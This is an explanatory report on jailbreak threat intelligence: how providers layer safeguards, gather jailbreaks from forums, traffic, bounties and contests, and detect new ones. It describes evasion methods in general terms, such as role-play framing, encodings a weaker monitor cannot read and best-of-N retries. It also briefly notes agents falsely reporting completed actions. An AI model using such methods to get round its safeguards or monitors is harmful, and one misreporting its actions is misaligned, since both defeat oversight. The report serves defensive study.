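# Tracking Jailbreak Techniques: How AI Providers Find, Classify and Share New Ways Around Safeguards

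## What a jailbreak is and what threat intelligence does

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that offer them (providers) try to stop them from helping anyone build a weapon, break into a network or run a fraud, but users keep finding wordings that get around the restrictions. Providers have begun to treat new jailbreaks roughly as security companies treat malware, meaning viruses and other hostile programs. They collect samples, sort them, try to work out who is using them and share the findings. In computer security, this work is called threat intelligence.

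### The layers a jailbreak has to pass

Providers of the best-defended models combine several safeguards. They train the model itself to decline dangerous requests (safety training). They also use safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read prompts or answers and block the harmful ones. They can control access, so that only vetted customers reach the least restricted version. And they can review usage afterwards for patterns of misuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case with all these layers. In June 2026 the company released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, which has heavy safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small number of trusted organisations doing defensive security work.

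Providers can update some layers faster than others. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a study of jailbreaks that circulated in 2023. A provider can retrain a separate classifier far more often.

The safeguards also look at different things, so getting past one need not defeat the rest. Suppose a user wraps a dangerous request in a story and the model's safety training fails to stop it from answering. A classifier that reads the answer may still catch it, because instructions for making a nerve agent look much the same whether or not a character recites them. If the classifier misses them too, a reviewer may later notice forty attempts at the same question in the account's history. Anthropic also adds what it calls a safety margin: it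 sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the block reaches only that probably harmless material. This means that the classifiers also refuse some requests from legitimate users.

One technique can still defeat several layers of safeguards at once. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives the example of an attacker who talks with a capable model in a language or encoding that the weaker monitoring model does not understand. Some monitors also cover only one kind of misuse, such as biological weapons, and AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same systems on other subjects.

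### Template and payload, universal and narrow

A typical jailbreak prompt combines a harmful request, called the payload, with the reusable text that carries it, called the template. Piet and colleagues call the template an exploit and write a malicious prompt as *e* ∥ *p*, the exploit *e* followed by the payload *p*. On 9 June 2023, the most popular template on JailbreakChat, a public website of the time, ended in a marked blank where users could insert a request without changing anything else.

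Anyone tracking jailbreaks needs to distinguish the template from the payload. A question about explosives may be alarming without a template, and a template is worth recording even if the person testing it asks only for a rude joke. To learn what a template can do, an analyst has to try it with payloads other than the one it arrived with.

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour or a few. Organisations define "universal" differently. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison of four leading models by a non-profit research group, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. AISI also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

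Piet and colleagues believed that most jailbreaks in circulation were universal, because a single-purpose one takes more effort to make and nobody else can reuse it. According to Anthropic, however, the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5, a heavily defended model, by the end of June 2026 were all minor, meaning that they reached into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguously harmful behaviour, but not to the core harmful behaviour that the company aims to block. In one of them, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Although the jailbreak was minor, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended them for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic, which had a stake in the result, found that every other model it tested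 could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

### Prompt injection

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, complained that people often confuse it with jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). By his definitions, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection refers only to attacks on applications that combine their developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text from somebody else.

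The usual example of prompt injection is a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The hidden instruction isn't dangerous in the way a weapon recipe is, so safety training gives the model no particular reason to refuse it. The attacker is a third party and the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If a provider responded to a prompt injection by banning the account, it would be banning the recruiter. Evidence of the injection is also elsewhere, in a document or web page that the user may never have read.

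However, Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that the security group OWASP's 2025 list of language-model risks and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both standard references, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Some counts of "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaks.

### Intelligence as a cycle

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), the US standards institute's handbook on the subject, uses the term "threat intelligence" only for information that somebody has combined, analysed or enriched until it gives the context for a decision. A folder of ten thousand raw jailbreak prompts does not yet meet that definition.

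Governments have long described intelligence work as a cycle that turns raw material into decisions. *How the IC Works*, the US intelligence agencies' account of themselves, lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. These steps apply fairly well to jailbreaks. A provider decides which harms matter most to it, then gathers prompts from its own traffic, public forums and researchers. It removes duplicates and translates or decodes prompts where needed. Analysts work out which prompts succeed, which belong together and who seems to be behind them. They send their findings to people who can act on them, and later check whether the action worked and how many harmless users it affected. If the analysts find a gap in what they know, the provider collects material to fill it in the next round.

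Unlike spies, who only report their findings to policymakers, an AI provider usually also acts on what it finds, by retraining a classifier, closing accounts or warning others. Warning others matters because attackers move between targets. Johnson and colleagues, quoting the security specialist Tony Sager, write that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

### Four levels of description

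An analyst can describe the same incident at four levels, and the choice affects how long the description stays useful.

| Level | What the analyst records | What an attacker must do to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | An exact string of text, an account detail | Reword the prompt or open a new account |
| Template | The reusable text and how it is built | Rewrite it and check that it still works |
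| Technique | The general method, such as role-play or encoding | Find another method that works |
| Actor | Who is behind a set of incidents, with what habits and aims | Change habits and aims, or stop |

The reasoning behind such a ranking comes from David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post about ordinary hacking. A security firm had just published a long report on a hacking group, and Bianco watched defenders load the report's list of domain names into their systems while paying little attention to an appendix on how the group's tools behaved. His pyramid ranks the traces an attack leaves by how much trouble blocking them causes the attacker.

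The bottom level is hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different hash, so an attacker can evade a blocked hash with no effort. Internet addresses are nearly as easy to change. A new domain name costs a little money and takes perhaps a day or two. The middle level is small peculiarities of the attacker's software, such as a misplaced semicolon in the line that identifies it to websites. If a defender blocks one of these, the attacker has to work out what gave the program away and fix it. The next level is the tools themselves, which take time to replace and to learn. The top level is tactics, techniques and procedures, the attacker's ways of working. An attacker who can no longer use these has to learn new behaviour or give up. In a follow-up post a week later, Bianco added that a defender needs only modest effort after the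 initial work of reaching this level, while the attacker has to put in new effort at every change.

Bianco offers examples but no measurements, though FAR.AI's test gives his argument some support for jailbreaks. The group broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the four models. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models, but every weakness belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. A provider that blocked those jailbreaks one by one would face hundreds more from the same software, whereas defences against the underlying techniques would cover most of what the software could produce.

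Working at the higher levels makes accurate detection harder. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), which develops Bianco's idea into a scoring method at the non-profit MITRE, recommends that defenders first look for signs that appear however an attacker carries out a technique, then keep those most specific to malicious use, and finally add exceptions that an attacker cannot easily hide behind. It describes a trade-off between resistance to evasion and accuracy. The trade-off is strong for jailbreaks because novelists also use role-play and many people write to models in several languages. A detector that flagged all role-play would be very hard to evade, but it would flag too much legitimate use to be useful.

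### How far the comparison with malware goes

Much of what malware analysts do also works for jailbreaks, because people reuse them. JailbreakChat let anyone submit a template, and members voted on whether it worked, so the successful ones rose to the top and spread. Variants also accumulate. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, which has to stop known attacks and, with luck, some new ones. Analysts can also name families of jailbreaks, as they do with malware.

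Jailbreaks differ from malware first in what counts as a sample. A malicious program is a discrete file with a fingerprint, but a jailbreak is ordinary language, and a paraphrase with no words in common may have the same effect. In its post, the National Cyber Security Centre warns against blocking known phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. The warning concerns prompt injection, but it applies equally to jailbreaks. Other language models can do the rewording, and Hong and colleagues list attacks that models write and refine as a separate category.

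A jailbreak may also work on one attempt and fail on the next. Hong and colleagues show that its success rate depends on the model, its settings, the defences around it, the sample of requests and the judge that decides whether an answer was harmful, as well as on the jailbreak itself. A low rate isn't always evidence of good safeguards, because the model may have been too weak to follow the disguised request. So a record that a template "works" is of little use unless it includes the test conditions.

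When malware exploits a flaw in a program, a programmer can often find and rewrite the faulty lines. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that flaws in a machine-learning model are harder to pin down because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, say that companies can still usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Such a fix differs from rewriting faulty code. Anthropic, for example, answered the Amazon report with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. A provider can't apply even this kind of fix to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because it no longer hosts the copy under attack.

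Providers have one advantage over antivirus companies. As long as a model runs on the provider's own servers, every attempt to jailbreak it passes through those servers.

### Why nobody expects complete prevention

Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and test results so far give little reason to disagree. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own toolkit. FAR.AI also says that finding no jailbreaks does not certify a model as secure.

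Finding a jailbreak can now take much more time and money. AISI describes two systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness; the second took more than seven hours and a newly invented jailbreak. FAR.AI puts the price of a jailbreak that worked in every domain it tested at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. It estimates that an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models, if one exists. An attacker who has put that much into a template wants to use it for as long as possible, and perhaps to pass it on. How long it keeps working depends on how soon the provider notices it, recognises its variants and hears from others who have already seen it.

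## Where new jailbreak techniques are found

A provider may come across a new jailbreak in its own traffic or on a public forum. It can also pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, or attack its own model to find them before others do. These sources differ in how soon they reveal a technique and in what they leave out.

### Public forums and underground markets

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe JailbreakHub, the first systematic survey of jailbreaks that ordinary users were sharing. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the posters' own tags, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly on which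 were jailbreaks.

Sorting the jailbreaks by wording gave 131 groups, which the paper calls communities. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine jailbreaks and lasted 42 days on average. The few larger groups lasted 208 days and typically spread to seven sources. Most contributors were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. An analyst who followed only those accounts would have seen about 250 postings.

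New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One group of prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach the websites, so anyone collecting only from open websites would have found it more than three months late. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

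Those figures cover ChatGPT's first year, and later collections look different. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) used software to collect posts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X between January and May 2025. The software filtered posts by keyword, then used a language model to check the remaining ones for relevance. The researchers tested the resulting 198 items on nine commercial models. Success on one model was a poor predictor of success on another, so a provider that finds a prompt on a forum has to test it on its own model.

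Criminal forums have become a less productive place to look for new jailbreaks. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 threads about AI from an archive of cybercrime forums and later extended the data to July 2026. Forum members had some early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where old jailbreaks keep working. Jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums in 2026, and members discussed increasingly elaborate methods.

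The same forums advertise "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their restrictions. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of requests for free access but no significant evidence that buyers had succeeded in using these services. People claiming to have developed one of them eventually wrote that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that a well-known jailbreak of ChatGPT would work as well or better. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) also found a small market, with 32 confirmed listings involving uncensored models among 16,106 from three underground forums. Its researchers searched for the names of models they already knew, so they would have missed sellers who did not name the model.

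Criminal forums are probably a better guide to which jailbreaks people use than to which are new. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier research showing that new classes of software exploit rarely, if ever, come from cybercriminals. Academics, security companies and governments find most of them, and criminals adapt their discoveries.

*New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, by Stevens, describes more activity. Between July 2025 and July 2026, researchers at Bitsight, a company that sells threat intelligence, found jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram, in direct messages and in marketplace-style conversations. Some prompts from 2023 were still circulating, but some users had moved on to repeatable workflows that disguise a request, retry it and test it on several models. Bitsight gains when a threat looks large, but its account agrees with Hughes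 and colleagues, academics who are generally sceptical of vendors' marketing, that jailbreaks are becoming more complex.

### The provider's own traffic

A provider's logs contain jailbreak attempts that nobody posts on a forum, along with the model's answers. But users send millions of messages a day, too many for any team to read, and many of them are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic tool of the same name that lets analysts look for patterns without reading the conversations.

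Clio first has a language model summarise each conversation, for instance by stating what task the user asked for, while leaving out anything that could identify a person. It then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses a standard algorithm to group similar summaries into clusters. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad heading such as writing assistance and work down to something specific.

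In ordinary research runs, Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. Another model then reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private details. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

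The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it would hide an attacker working alone. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum and the final privacy check, and allows the results to be traced to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. In one investigation, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that were using an identical, complex prompt structure to get the model to engage in sexually explicit role-play. In another, a network of accounts was generating keywords for search-engine spam, though no single conversation broke the rules. Several of the schemes Clio uncovered varied their format enough to get past a simple search for matching text.

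Clio can also show where safety classifiers fail. Anthropic had a model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and Anthropic examined the clusters where they disagreed. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation of it, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

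This kind of analysis depends on a behaviour appearing many times. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A new template that one person has used three times is unlikely to form its own cluster.

### How long a provider needs to keep the data

A provider can compare conversations only if it has kept them. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them, and Clio's safety runs excluded some of these customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers with such contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N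 jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same request hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that one version gets through. A system that judges each request separately and keeps no record of it cannot detect the series. According to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the research firm Forrester's advice to business customers, Anthropic's stated aims also include catching new jailbreaks and reducing false alarms.

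By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes everything except flagged material and what the law requires it to keep.

Thirty days of logs is enough to spot a burst of variations, but it limits how far back an analyst can search. In 2023, the "Anarchy" template circulated privately for 109 days before it reached a public website. A provider that learned of such a template only when it became public would already have deleted the first uses, unless a classifier had flagged them.

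Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an alternative that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, but they send warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the 30-day rule, includes Fable 5.2 from November 2026 and says eligible customers may use it with zero retention until the new system is ready.

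In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a way to find patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI staff see the content. If the system detects misuse, OpenAI learns what kind it is and how severe. The customer can investigate in its own records and may choose to share more with OpenAI.

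Both designs can help stop an attack, but they are less useful for collecting new techniques. An analyst who learns only that a serious biological alert occurred doesn't know whether the prompt used role-play, an encoding or something nobody has seen before. The customer has the prompt but may not have the expertise to recognise a new technique or any reason to pass it on.

### Bounties and public contests

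A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic first ran an invitation-only programme on its released models with HackerOne, a company that manages such schemes. Anthropic then gave participants early access to unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later round that raised the maximum to $25,000. Participants in that round attacked a new version of the company's classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

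SecurityWeek reported that outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty programme before the release of Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence of how hard universal jailbreaks had become to find, but it is of little use for estimating how many narrow ones existed. After the dispute over the Amazon report, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, where researchers can submit any potential jailbreak of Fable 5 related to cyberattacks. The company also said it was setting up a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

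0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, buys jailbreaks that affect many companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* sets out five standard tests: instructions for two illegal drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax, and the exact text of part of a Harry Potter book. To qualify for submission, a result must score at least 70%, or 80% for the book. 0DIN considers three developers' models, including xAI's Grok, too willing to break their own rules, so the jailbreak must also work on at least one other model. These conditions keep out trivial findings, but they also steer researchers away from fraud and hacking, which none of the five tests covers.

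Public contests attract far more people. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a platform called the Arena, where participants attack models without knowing their names. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. The contest of 16 to 27 November 2026 drew 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the least resistant.

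The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to the number of techniques. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an Arena contest in which 464 people tried prompt injections on 13 models, in two main waves over two weeks. They produced 8,648 successful attacks from 271,588 chats. The organisers had removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which catches only exact copies, so a participant could account for dozens of successes by changing one word of a good template each time. Somebody still had to group the attacks by technique.

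Contests can supply new techniques regularly as well as quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan repeated the prompt-injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and lists the UK and US government institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as partners. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Arena contest, describes how the organisers add successful attacks to benchmarks so that later models are tested against them too. How widely findings are shared beyond the sponsors depends on the contest's confidentiality terms.

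### Professional testers and government institutes

Professional red teams can spend weeks on a single system, sometimes with access the public lacks. According to Anthropic's account, reported by Quartz (2026), the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release and found no universal jailbreak. AISI had broken every system it tested up to December 2025, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak in these models is some evidence that they are harder to break. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, later examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them.

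Experts test models early, but only for a limited time, and they concentrate on the worst outcomes. The export controls that followed the Amazon researchers' report came only three days after Fable 5's release. The researchers' technique was minor, and testers looking for universal jailbreaks may have found similar techniques and thought them unimportant.

Governments can also recruit kinds of people that a professional team would not include. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a late 2024 exercise, run with the US standards institute NIST, that was open to any adult living in the United States. 457 people enrolled to attack three models. In a challenge organised by Singapore's government, participants looked for biased answers across nine countries and their languages. An English-speaking team would have missed much of this bias.

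Much of what the public learns from professional testing comes from system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models. These usually contain success rates and broad descriptions rather than working prompts. Gray Swan also publishes success rates, estimating that one attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance for biological ones, but it keeps its test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. Another provider can learn from such reports that a weakness exists, and perhaps what type it is, but has to ask for the working prompt or rediscover it.

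### Automated search

Software can also search for jailbreaks. Usually, one model writes an attack, another judges the target model's answer, and the software uses the result to choose its next attempt. It can try more prompts in a day than a contest's participants could, and the provider can run it before release and again after every change to the safeguards.

Gasmi and colleagues note that automated attackers tend to settle on a few approaches that work and repeat them, although newer methods also reward the software for trying something different. Even a large automated search may only recombine known techniques. FAR.AI's several hundred thousand prompts, for example, exposed no new class of weakness.

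Automated tools can also be wrong about whether an attack worked, particularly when the target is an agent, a model that carries out tasks with other software. An agent may report that it has deleted a file when it hasn't, or do something forbidden without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (2026), a test of commercial red-teaming services on ten agent applications and 46 attack scenarios, therefore uses separate programs to check what happened inside the application.

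### What each source over-represents

Jailbreak reports on forums include a disproportionate share of boasts. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that after one researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the episode shows why an analyst should reproduce a jailbreak before recording it. Collection methods can make the bias worse. The *PrompTrend* software gave priority to Reddit threads with a lot of discussion, which favours jailbreaks that people enjoy talking about. People with a jailbreak that still works also have good reason not to share it.

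Searching with a language model adds another bias. Hughes and colleagues used one to pick out forum threads about AI-assisted coding and compared them with samples drawn at random and by topic. The threads the model chose were longer and more obviously relevant, but on their own they gave a "wholly misleading" picture, because the model had left out far more common uses of AI that nobody had told it to look for. An analyst who asks a model to find jailbreaks resembling known ones should likewise expect it to miss common techniques that the request didn't describe.

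Payment rules in bounties and contests influence what people look for. If only a universal jailbreak earns $25,000, a researcher who finds a narrow but dangerous one has less reason to write it up. Contest participants attack the behaviours on the organisers' list and stop when the prizes end. They also face no penalty for failed attempts, whereas a criminal who sends thousands of clumsy ones may lose their account.

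*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared prompts from specialist jailbreak communities with conversations on general chat platforms and found mostly negligible or small differences in complexity. Equally complex prompts can use quite different techniques, so this doesn't show that forums offer a fair sample of techniques. The finding also means that an analyst can't pick jailbreaks out of ordinary traffic by looking for unusually complicated prompts.

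Boasting and prize rules don't shape user traffic, but analysts tend to see only the part that an existing detector has flagged. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a flag is the usual reason for a person to read a conversation and for the company to keep it longer. Random samples, such as those Clio can analyse, make analysts less dependent on flags for finding common behaviour, but they seldom include anything rare. A new technique can therefore stay out of all these collections if its inventor tells nobody and uses it only a handful of times, unless a detector flags a prompt unlike any it has processed before.

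## Detecting jailbreaks that no one has catalogued

A detector learns from examples, so it works best on jailbreaks similar to those already collected. Researchers can't easily measure how fast a detector falls behind, because privacy rules keep them from seeing providers' traffic and most public collections of jailbreaks have no dates. Piet and colleagues therefore built a dated collection, JailbreaksOverTime, and used it to test two ways of catching new jailbreaks. One is to keep retraining a detector on recent prompts, and the other is to check what a prompt can make a model do, regardless of its wording.

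### Ten months of jailbreaks in order

The collection runs from February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the JailbreakChat website to track the votes on 76 templates, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Each draw had an even chance of simulating a novice, who chooses a template with a probability proportional to its net votes, or an experienced user, who chooses in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. A template that was popular in June therefore appears often in June's data.

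The other 900 came from JailbreakHub, the forum collection that Shen and colleagues had assembled. Of the 2,674 prompts left after duplicates were removed, 1,036 were unusable because they were single-purpose role-play stories that could not carry a different request. Most of the usable templates had no request attached, so the researchers added a different harmful request to each one, which kept the detector from simply memorising the requests. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a set of real conversations with a public chatbot.

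The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter language model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data, and then left it unchanged. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks. Nine months later it missed 5.5%, at a false positive rate (the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged) of 0.1%. It missed more because the attacks had changed over time, which is known as drift.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

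A provider could correct for drift by having people label every new prompt and retraining the detector each week, but the labelling would cost far too much. Piet and colleagues instead tried self-training, which needs no human labels after the first month. Each week the current detector labels the new prompts. The system treats those labels as correct, adds them to the training data and trains a new detector to label the following week's prompts.

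Over the whole period, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false positive rate, while the unchanged detector caught 95.8%. Weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt also reached 99.7%, so human labelling would not have raised the detection rate.

Self-training worked because jailbreaks in the collection changed slowly. When a detector recognises a slightly altered template, it adds the template to its training data, which helps it catch the next alteration. Self-training can also reinforce mistakes, because a detector retrained on a jailbreak wrongly labelled harmless learns to let similar ones through.

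The method therefore needs enough human labels at the start. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on correct labels. Retraining less often lowered the detection rate. After the same one-week start, the self-trained detector caught 95.6% when retrained monthly and 95.5% when retrained every two months or not at all. With a month of initial labels, however, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of data.

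The researchers also tried to save money by retraining only on the half of the prompts that were hardest for the detector to classify, but this failed. At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% achieved by the detector that was never retrained.

The way the researchers built the collection probably inflates self-training's score. They drew 3,000 jailbreaks from only 76 templates, an average of about 40 per template, so the detector had usually seen a jailbreak's template before with a different payload. The 99.7% figure is good evidence that self-training can keep up as templates rise and fall in popularity, but much weaker evidence that a self-trained detector would recognise a new technique the first time it appeared.

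### Testing what a prompt can do

Piet and colleagues designed their second method, active monitoring, to detect techniques unlike any in the training data. It tests whether a suspicious template still works with other payloads.

A moderation tool first checks each of the model's answers for harmful content, and the system drops every exchange in which the answer was harmless. This step takes little compute and removes most ordinary traffic. For each remaining exchange, another language model separates the template from the payload, which it did correctly in 95% of tests. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends the results to a small model, Mistral-7B. Each of the ten asks for a different kind of harm, and the researchers chose requests that Mistral-7B refuses without a jailbreak. The moderation tool labels the ten answers, and the system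 flags the template if they contain at least five distinct kinds of harm.

Counting kinds of harm is more reliable than counting harmful answers. Given a long role-play prompt, a model may ignore the inserted request and continue the original story. All ten answers would then be harmful in the same way, so counting kinds of harm would give the template a score of one instead of ten.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, including failed ones. Some false alarms occurred because the moderation tool reacted to words such as "wound" and "abuse", and others because Mistral sometimes answers harmful requests without any jailbreak.

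Active monitoring did worse than self-training on the 2023 jailbreaks, but better on attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that search for jailbreaks automatically and whose output was not in the collection. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer, active monitoring caught 79% of GCG's and 51% of AutoDAN's, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Most of the attacks that active monitoring missed were partly nonsensical text, which the model could not separate correctly into template and payload.

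The two methods also make different mistakes. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those.

However, active monitoring detects a jailbreak only after it has worked at least once. It also misses narrow jailbreaks, because their templates fail with other payloads. This matters more for the best-defended models of 2026, where most jailbreaks may be narrow. A template might also work on the provider's own model but not on the small model used for the test, or the reverse, so a provider would want to run the test on a copy of the model it is protecting.

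### Why most alarms can be false

Very few prompts are jailbreaks, so even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a provider receives 10 million prompts a day and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak. A detector as good as the self-trained one would catch 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks. It would also flag 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 prompts, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

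More generally, let *b* be the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, *t* the share of jailbreaks that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is very small, *f* affects this share much more than *t* does. In the example, catching every jailbreak would add three true alarms a day, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones.

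The result depends heavily on how common jailbreaks are:

| Share of prompts that are jailbreaks | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, as in JailbreaksOverTime | 1,651,000 | 8,300 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 365, as in WildChat | 27,300 | 9,970 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000, as in the example | 997 | 9,999 | 9% |

The middle row comes from Piet and colleagues, who found 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 supposedly harmless prompts while cleaning the WildChat data. They read only the prompts that had produced a harmful answer, so the true number was probably higher. But an open chatbot in 2023 may have attracted more people trying jailbreaks than a paid business service does now.

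In the example, active monitoring's 1% false positive rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for analysts, and doubt that it is suitable for retraining a detector automatically. Analysts would still need a way to reduce the number of alerts they review, perhaps by starting with templates that appear in several accounts.

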